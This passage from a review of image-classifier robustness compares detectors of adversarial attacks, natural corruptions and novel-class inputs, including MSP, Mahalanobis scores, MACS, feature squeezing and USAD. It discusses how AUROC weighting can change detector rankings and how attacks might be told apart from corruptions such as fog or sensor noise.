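Both predictions held for the full consistency score, which beat the MSP on attacks in all 42 runs, at every budget. Kalita and Singh had not predicted the result in the fourth row, where checking consistency under slight noise alone was the best of these methods at detecting house numbers but, at the largest budget, nearly as bad as the MSP at detecting attacks. The added noise may be too weak to disturb a strong perturbation, so the wrong label looks stable.

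The consistency score detects adversarial inputs less well as the perturbation budget grows, while the Mahalanobis score detects them better. Larger perturbations may be harder to undo with mild changes to the input, and may push the features further from those of the training data. Testing at only one budget would miss this trend.

How well consistency finds classification errors depends on why the images are difficult. On clean images, it did worse than the MSP for the same 14 networks (0.90 against 0.92). This fits the earlier argument from the flip inequality. Kalita and Singh also tested that argument directly on another group of networks and found that, among images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.515.

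On CIFAR-10-C, consistency was again slightly worse than the logit margin when averaged over 19 corruptions (0.828 against 0.835). It was about 0.04 worse on blur corruptions but 0.05 to 0.11 better on the four kinds of noise. The classifiers were also most overconfident on noise, where their average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. A score based only on how the classifier's output changes when the image is blurred reached 0.878 on noise, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise probably caused the original label.

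A detector could combine consistency with confidence and learn when to use each. Kalita and Singh tried this and measured how much adding consistency improved error detection on noisy images:

| Labelled images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise, among other corruptions | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
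| Every group of corruptions except noise | +0.002 |

The gain from adding consistency nearly vanishes when the combined detector is fitted without noise. With blur held out instead, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046. Fitting and evaluating a combined detector on the same corruptions would therefore show an improvement that disappears when the camera develops a different fault.

On a mixture of clean and attacked images, by contrast, consistency was far better at ranking errors, with an AUROC of 0.87 at 2/255 against 0.32 for the MSP. However, these attacks aren't designed to evade the consistency check, and the detector-aware version described earlier reduced the check's detection AUROC to below 0.1.

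### Why the rankings reverse

A detector usually flags either low scores or high scores, but not both. For example, flagging low confidence can catch images in which fog hides the object, but PGD attacks raise confidence. Flagging high confidence instead would raise the MSP's AUROC from 0.02 to 0.98 for attacks at 8/255, but lower it from 0.89 to 0.11 for images of house numbers.

Flagging images with unusually low or unusually high confidence could catch both corrupted and adversarial inputs, but an attacker could easily evade this check by perturbing an image only until its confidence looks normal. Hendrycks and Gimpel did something similar with a modified attack that imitated the softmax outputs of clean images.

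Not all attacks raise the classifier's confidence. Capelli and colleagues tested four attacks on two CIFAR-100 networks. With their settings, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack made the wrong label only slightly more likely than the right one, so the classifier's confidence was low. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) detected these attacks with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96. PGD and a similar multi-step attack continued until the classifier was confident, and the MSP's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56.

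Feature-based scores can reverse for a related reason. Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that novel-class images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, while attacked images may produce unusually long ones. A score that treats short vectors as suspicious therefore gets better at detecting novel classes but may get worse at detecting attacks. Their ResNet-50 results fit this explanation. Scoring images by the length of the logit vector gave an AUROC of 0.83 on corruptions but only 0.13 on PGD images computed against that network.

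*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies how a detector should transform each feature before computing the energy score, so that the result best separates ordinary from abnormal features and discards everything else. The best transformation depends on the assumed distribution of the abnormal features. It can resemble ReAct's cap on large values if they follow a bell curve, but it sets small values to zero if extreme values are more common. A detector designed for one distribution may therefore not work on another.

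The size of a reversal also varies between studies. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 0.02 for the MSP, Kozyra and Reinert measured 0.13, and Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.44. The networks and attack settings differ, so comparing AUROCs across papers doesn't show which detector is better, and comparisons within a study are much safer.

### How the number of datasets decides the winner

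Because AUROC is a probability over random pairs of images, the AUROC for a mixture of conditions is a weighted average. If a share w_c of the abnormal images comes from condition c, and all conditions use the same ordinary images, then

AUROC_all = Σ_c w_c · AUROC_c

An average over datasets is therefore the AUROC for an imaginary stream in which every dataset supplies equally many images. Kozyra and Reinert average in this way. Their ImageNet comparison has ten sets of attacked images and five of novel data, so attacks have two thirds of the weight:

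ViM: (10 × 0.376 + 5 × 0.943) / 15 = 0.57

SCOPED: (10 × 0.787 + 5 × 0.479) / 15 = 0.68

With the two conditions weighted equally, ViM scores 0.66 and SCOPED 0.63, which reverses their order. The top-ranked detector also depends on the weights. In the paper, the 100-class version of TASTE ranks first with 0.80, ahead of the Mahalanobis score with 0.76. With five attack sets and ten novel ones, the Mahalanobis score would lead by 0.84 to 0.82. It leads when novel data have more than about 55% of the weight.

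The CIFAR-10 comparison covers ten attack sets, 19 corruptions, 11 kinds of small movement and five novel datasets. The novel datasets get only one ninth of the weight, which favours TASTE because it performs worse on them than on the other groups. If the four groups are weighted equally, TASTE still comes first, but its lead over the Mahalanobis score shrinks from 0.024 to 0.011.

BROAD averages within each kind of shift first and then weights the five kinds equally, so adding another attack doesn't make attacks count for more. Equal weights are still a choice, and few systems receive as many two-object photographs as blurred ones. Pooled averages have the same problem at a fixed threshold, as the example of detectors A and B showed.

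### Combining scores with a mixture model

If each score misses something different, an obvious remedy is to combine several. Guille-Escuret and colleagues compute up to eight scores for each image and treat them as the coordinates of a point. They fit a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to the points from correctly classified ordinary photographs, so the method needs no abnormal images. It flags a new image if its point lies where the mixture has low density.

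It can notice an unusual combination even when each score looks normal. Suppose two scores, measured in standard deviations from their means, have a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary images. A new image with scores of 1.5 and −1.5 is not remarkable on either one. But its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is

(1.5² + 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5 + 1.5²) / (1 − 0.9²) = 45

For an image with scores of 1.5 and 1.5, the squared distance is only 2.4. An attacked image with high confidence and unfamiliar features could stand out in this way.

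On the vision transformer, the mixture's AUROC was 0.95 on novel classes, 0.83 on attacks, 0.78 on generated images, 0.93 on corruptions and 0.73 on two-object images. Some individual scores did better on some kinds of input, but the best of them averaged 0.78, compared with 0.84 for the mixture. On the ResNet-50, the version of the mixture designed for that network averaged 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the best single score.

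Computing the eight scores takes 10 to 14 times as long as classifying the image. A faster version with five scores adds only 19% to 25% to the classification time, and its average AUROC on the transformer was 0.83. On PGD images computed against the ResNet-50, however, its AUROC on that network was 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the eight-score version designed for the ResNet-50. The difference between the two versions is much smaller when averaged over all attacks.

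The mixture is also worse than the MSP at detecting errors on normal photographs. On the ResNet-50, the five-score version had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 for the MSP. A company whose camera mostly takes clear pictures of known objects would detect errors less accurately in exchange for protection against rarer problems. Keeping the MSP as a separate check would avoid this, but the system would no longer have one score for everything.

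### Following a prediction through the layers

MACS, the method that Capelli and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses one score for errors, corruptions, novel data and attacks. It checks whether a prediction developed through the network in the usual way for its class:

1. At each chosen layer, compress the activations into a short vector.
2. Assign the vector to clusters found in the training data. From the labels of the training images in those clusters, estimate the probability of each class.
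3. Put the estimates from all layers side by side to form a map, with one row per class and one column per layer.
4. Compare the map with the average map of confidently and correctly classified training images that have the same label. The score is the cosine similarity between the two, and a low value is suspicious.

If an attack makes the last layer predict "cat" while the earlier layers still indicate "dog", the map will look wrong for a cat. MACS can therefore detect a problem even when the final confidence is high.

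The table gives results on CIFAR-100 for a convolutional network (VGG16) and a vision transformer. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the test included only those that fooled the classifier.

| Network and score | Errors | Scenes | House numbers | Hardest of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, MSP | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| VGG16, feature squeezing | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
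| VGG16, MACS | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, MSP | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, feature squeezing | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Transformer, MACS | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

MACS's performance does not collapse in the last column as the MSP's does. MACS also did well on corruptions, where it beat every other method on the transformer that had no corrupted images to learn from.

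Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues designed in 2017 only to catch attacks, surprisingly performed about as well as MACS across these columns, and better on VGG16. Only the tests on errors and novel data revealed that it works so broadly. On corruptions it was weaker than MACS, at least on the transformer.

Neither method has a higher AUROC than the MSP on ordinary errors. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers, MACS accepts slightly fewer errors than the MSP, with 63% against 65% on VGG16 and 55% against 57% on the transformer. Both still accept more than half of the errors, even though the AUROCs are 0.83 to 0.90. All four attacks target only the classifier, so the results don't cover an attacker who tries to make the whole map look normal.

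### One adjustable curve

The information-theoretic framework is simpler than a mixture or a map. The best way to transform the features depends on what the abnormal images look like, so the framework replaces the fixed rule with a curve that has three straight pieces and seven adjustable settings. The detector applies this curve to every feature and then computes the energy score. ReAct corresponds to a curve whose last piece is flat.

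The settings have to be chosen using examples. For one ImageNet test, the researchers used images of pure random noise as the abnormal examples, then tested on eight datasets of novel images. The AUROC was 0.894 on a ResNet-50 and 0.811 on a vision transformer. VRA-P, an earlier method of reshaping features, reached 0.886 on the ResNet-50 but only 0.357 on the transformer. Adjusting the curve for each network avoided most of this drop. But choosing the settings with one kind of abnormal image carries the same risk as fitting Mahalanobis weights on one dataset, because another kind may need a different curve.

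The researchers also tested on BROAD and on other datasets with covariate shifts. They report that their method ranked among the top three of 21 on every dataset and network, which no other method achieved. This is good evidence of consistency, but a method can rank high and still detect poorly if all its competitors are weak. In BROAD's original results for the ResNet-50, an AUROC of only 0.69 on attacks and 0.61 on generated images was enough for third place among the 17 existing scores.

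## Telling an attack from a natural corruption

A system can reject a flagged image without knowing what went wrong with it, but whoever handles the alarm needs to know the cause. Dust on the lens means someone should clean it, while an attack means someone should check who sent the image and what else they have sent. Most detectors in the earlier sections give only one suspicion score, and a high score can mean either a natural corruption or an attack. The layer-comparison detector, for example, flagged 79% of pixelated images that nobody had attacked.

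### A three-way test

Testing for the cause requires three groups of images (clean, corrupted and attacked) and three possible verdicts. The rates in this table are invented.

| Actual image | Verdict: clean | Verdict: corrupted | Verdict: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Corrupted | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Attacked | 10% | 25% | 65% |

This detector looks good when the two kinds of alarm are merged, flagging 80% of corrupted images and 90% of attacked ones with 6% false alarms. The separate columns show that it also mislabels 10% of corrupted images as attacks and 25% of attacks as corruption.

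The harm each error does depends on the conditions. Suppose fog covers the view all day, and the camera supplies 9,900 fogged images and 100 attacked ones. The security team gets 990 false alerts and 65 real ones. Another 25 attacks go to the maintenance team, who will probably attribute them to the fog.

### Noise and attacks on photographs of faces

Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at the three-way test in *Discerning the Chaos*. They trained a vision transformer on five versions of each photograph: the original, two attacked copies and two noisy copies. Training pulled the features of each version towards their own centre and pushed attacked and noisy images apart. The researchers then froze the network and added three layers that sort images into clean, attacked and noisy.

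The table shows results for a gender classifier on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. BIM is a multi-step attack similar to PGD.

| Images | Used in training | Classifier accuracy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| FGSM | yes | 4.9% | 99.98% |
| PGD | yes | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | yes | 97.8% | 91.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | yes | 98.1% | 99.6% |
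| BIM | no | 0.02% | 99.9% |
| Speckle noise | no | 97.8% | 94.3% |

These figures are high for a three-way decision, but the test was fairly easy. The noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points, so it was far milder than the corruptions that cause most errors. The attacks and noises left out of training closely resemble the ones used in it. The face tests also leave out fog and blur. These look much less like an attack than noise does, but a detector that wasn't trained on them could still misclassify them.

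The table also doesn't show how the detector labelled the images it got wrong. If it labelled the other 8.7% of Gaussian-noise images as clean, the errors did little harm, since the classifier labelled nearly all of those images correctly. If it labelled them as attacked, a grainy camera would trigger a security alert for about one picture in 12.

Jain and colleagues trained the detector on a smaller set of faces, using FGSM and DeepFool instead. It correctly classified 95.1% of PGD images but only 84.2% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Neither attack was used in training. It misclassified 8.1% of clean photographs.

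### What sensor noise does to a high-frequency detector

Another approach looks for a physical difference between attacks and ordinary images. In July 2026 Corbino, in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposed a score that needs neither training nor access to the classifier. Natural photographs are mostly smooth, with sharp changes at edges, while FGSM and PGD add fine, almost random patterns everywhere. The score therefore compares the differences between neighbouring pixels with the overall brightness:

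T = (weighted sum of squared differences) / (sum of squared pixel values)

Corbino gave an example using one photograph of peppers and a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the simplest version of the score, FGSM raised T to 4.1 times its clean value and PGD to 1.9 times. A smooth wave of the same height changed T by less than 1%, so the score depends on more than the size of a change.

Sensor noise isn't smooth, though. Suppose every pixel gets independent noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two neighbours gains a variance of 2σ², because both of them contribute. Each pixel has one neighbour to its right and one below, so the top of the fraction grows by about 4σ² per pixel, while the bottom grows by σ². If g is the clean image's squared differences per pixel and m its squared brightness per pixel, then

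T ≈ (g + 4σ²) / (m + σ²)

For the peppers, g/m was 0.023. For pure noise the ratio is 4, so adding noise pushes T up, whoever or whatever added it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much noise raises T. FGSM changed pixel values by up to 16 brightness steps. If its signs are as close to random as Corbino describes, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 16 steps should raise T about as much as FGSM did. The increase is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so noise of about 9 steps would match the PGD attack. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of about 20 steps and would raise T to roughly six times its clean value, well above either attack.

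Blur causes the opposite error, a missed attack. Suppose a lens is out of focus and T for the clean picture falls from 0.023 to 0.010. If a PGD attack adds about 0.022, as it did on the sharp picture, T rises to 0.032 instead of 0.045. A threshold of 0.04 would catch the attack on the sharp picture but miss it on the blurred one. One photograph also isn't enough to tell how much T varies between clean images. A clean picture of grass, for example, might score higher than the attacked peppers.

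### An AUROC of 0.99 under Gaussian noise

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim to have solved the problem, stating that its detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks. The detector converts each pixel value to a whole number and moves it up or down to a neighbouring prime, with a secret string of bits deciding the direction. For example, 38 becomes either 37 or 41. The detector then compares the image's nearest neighbours among these rounded images with its nearest neighbours in the classifier's features. An attack should disturb the two sets of neighbours differently. A small trained classifier uses six measures of the mismatch to decide whether the image has been attacked.

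For Gaussian noise from the CIFAR-10-C collection, Kaul and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.4%, an AUROC of 0.99, a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.96. Their table doesn't name the two groups of images that the detector had to separate, and the same numbers fit two opposite results:

- If the positives are attacked images and the negatives are noisy ones, the detector called about 3% of noisy images attacks (assuming equal groups).
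- If the positives are noisy images and the negatives are clean ones, it called about 96% of noisy images attacks.

The researchers presumably meant something like the first reading, since their conclusion makes sense only that way. Even then, the table covers only one corruption. Their text lists the collection's other corruptions, including fog, frost and pixelation, but gives no results for them.

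The paper's main experiments give more reason for doubt, because they count Gaussian blur and rotation by 8 degrees as attacks. The blur has a fixed width and doesn't depend on the classifier, so an out-of-focus lens could produce much the same picture. The detector flagged 73% of the blurred images and 95% of the rotated ones. The paper treats these as correct detections, but they would be false alarms if the camera had just been out of focus or tilted.

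The proofs don't show that attacks differ from random noise either. Kaul and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as a change of at most ε per pixel value, whether or not it was computed to fool the classifier. The main term in their guaranteed gap between clean and attacked images grows with the size of the change and the number of pixels. Taken literally, this term would also apply to random noise of the same size. A proof that attacks differ from noise would need to use a property that noise lacks, such as an attack's consistent push towards a wrong label.

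### A harmless shift in batches of images

A harmless change can also set off USAD, the test that compares a whole batch with clean reference images. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens with CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set. They compared batches of 50 of these photographs with batches of 50 PGD images at 4/255 and tested USAD's two measures separately.

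| Measure | New photographs flagged | PGD flagged | PGD flagged, with 1% of new photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability under noise | 7.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Spread of features | 9.8% | 100% | 99.9% |

False alarms rose only modestly above the usual 5%, and the last column shows that a stricter threshold removes most of them with almost no downside. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether a batch differs more than an acceptable shift would explain, instead of whether it differs at all. This is sensible, and setting the limit requires only examples of harmless conditions.

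The limit works here because the harmless shift is much smaller than the attack. CIFAR-10.1 contains ordinary clear photographs, so the result doesn't show what would happen in fog, where the shift could easily be larger than the attack. The limit would then have to be so high that it would miss attacks. The attacked batches also contained no clean images, and USAD already missed many batches in which only ten of the 50 images were attacked.

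The spread measure also squares the difference between the batch's spread and that of the reference images, so it doesn't show which is larger. That information might help to tell an attack from a natural corruption, for example if fog drew features together and an attack scattered them.

### Images that are both corrupted and attacked

An image can be noisy and attacked at the same time, and then none of the three verdicts fully describes it. It works better to ask separately whether the image quality has dropped and whether someone has altered the image to fool the classifier. If both answers are yes, the maintenance and security teams both need to respond.

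In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) studied such images using adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker can stick on an object. They placed ten patches on photographs and added moderate Gaussian, shot or impulse noise. The table gives results for four of their ten ImageNet classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and Gaussian noise | Attack success, patch | Attack success, patch and Gaussian noise |
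|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 11.7% | 39.4% |
| Vision transformer | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The accuracy columns show lower accuracy with noise and the patch together than with the patch alone, but noise might have caused most of the extra errors by itself. Determining whether noise makes the patch more effective would also require the accuracy with noise alone, which Kumar and Agarwal don't report.

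The success rates are better evidence. With a patch, ResNet-50 mislabels 39.1% of images but the success rate is only 7.0%, so the success rate presumably counts only images that receive the label the patch was designed to produce. Noise alone would rarely produce that label, yet adding noise raised the success rate for all ten classifiers and nearly quadrupled it for ResNet-50. This is probably because noise weakens the evidence for the real object more than it weakens the patch, which is a bold pattern.

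Noise reduced the accuracy of patch detection less than that of image classification. Kumar and Agarwal trained a simple classifier on features that a standard network extracted from noise-free images with and without one patch. In the noisy tests, they added noise to images both with and without patches, so a detector that labeled every noisy image an attack would have scored only 50%.

| Patch in the test | COCO photographs | COCO with noise | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet with noise |
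|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 97.8% | 95.9% | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| Different from training | 79.9% | about 74% | 76.9% | about 71% |

An unfamiliar patch therefore lowered the detector's accuracy by about 20 points, and noise lowered it by another two to six. Three standard ways of varying the training images made little difference. Accuracy on unfamiliar noisy patches was between 78% and 81% with them, compared with 80% without. (These figures are higher than the table's because they come from the patch that worked best for training.) The paper reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether noise led to more false alarms or more missed patches.

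A patch is large and visible, so these results may not carry over to small perturbations spread across the image. Light compression can weaken such perturbations. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks that disguise AI-generated pictures as real ones. Saving the attacked pictures as JPEGs at quality 90 made the attacks slightly less effective, but heavier compression harmed the detectors' own performance more than it helped them against the attacks. Severe corruptions can help an attacker. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studied classifiers that keep adjusting to the images they receive. Attacks on them generally succeeded more often under severe noise, blur or contrast changes and least often under brightness changes.

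Corruption can also remove the signs of an attack. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) smoothed each picture with a small median filter and measured the change in a deepfake detector's output, much as feature squeezing does. For the best of six deepfake detectors, this change separated attacked pictures from clean ones with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.98, but the signal collapsed at JPEG quality 70. The attack may still work after compression removes this signal. Kim and colleagues simulated JPEG compression at every step of building their own attack so that the perturbation would survive it.

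### Does the cause matter if the label is wrong?

One could argue that a system doesn't need to tell attacks from natural corruptions, because labelling a dog "cat" is equally wrong whether the image was fogged or attacked, and the system should reject both. The definitions in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) fit this view. They count any change as adversarial if it leaves the true label the same and makes the classifier wrong, so fog that causes a misclassification is an adversarial perturbation even though nobody intended it.

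Their own distinction is between safe changes, which preserve the true label, and unsafe ones, which alter it. They measure how close a change δ comes to altering the true label of an image x:

threat(x, δ) = the largest value of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u

An unsafe direction is one that eventually leads to an image of another class, and g is the distance along it to the point where the true label changes. Suppose the label changes 10 units away in the direction (1, 0) and no other direction is unsafe. The changes (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5) all have size 5, but their threats are 0.5, 0.3 and 0. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes.

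This explains why the size of a change is a poor measure of danger. In one example, noise, motion blur and stronger colours each changed some pixel values by 240/255, and the picture still showed a rose hip. But the formula can't identify an attack. A successful attack on a picture of a panda is "safe" by this formula, because the picture still shows a panda. The formula also requires the original image and the change separately, whereas a deployed detector receives only their sum. It is better suited to deciding which changes a classifier should withstand.

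The decision to reject an image doesn't depend on whether it was attacked or naturally corrupted, but the distinction matters for predicting later errors. The error rate in fog is a fair guide to the error rate in similar fog later, whereas a low error rate on past attacks is weak evidence about future ones, because an attacker adapts and can reuse any image that gets through.

A detector can't determine intent from an image's pixels. Someone can smear a lens on purpose, and the resulting images may be identical to those from a lens that got dirty by accident. At best, a detector can recognise that a change was computed to fool a classifier. But the operator can also compare images across times and sources. Fog affects every image from a camera for hours and appears on neighbouring cameras too, while attacked images may all come from one account. Sorting a day's flagged images by source may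 reveal more about the cause than any score computed from a single image.

Rejecting a flagged image first and looking for the cause afterwards is safest. If the system cleaned up images that the detector classified as corrupted and then accepted their labels, an attacker would gain by adding noise until an image was classified that way. None of the studies above reports a test against an attacker who tries this.
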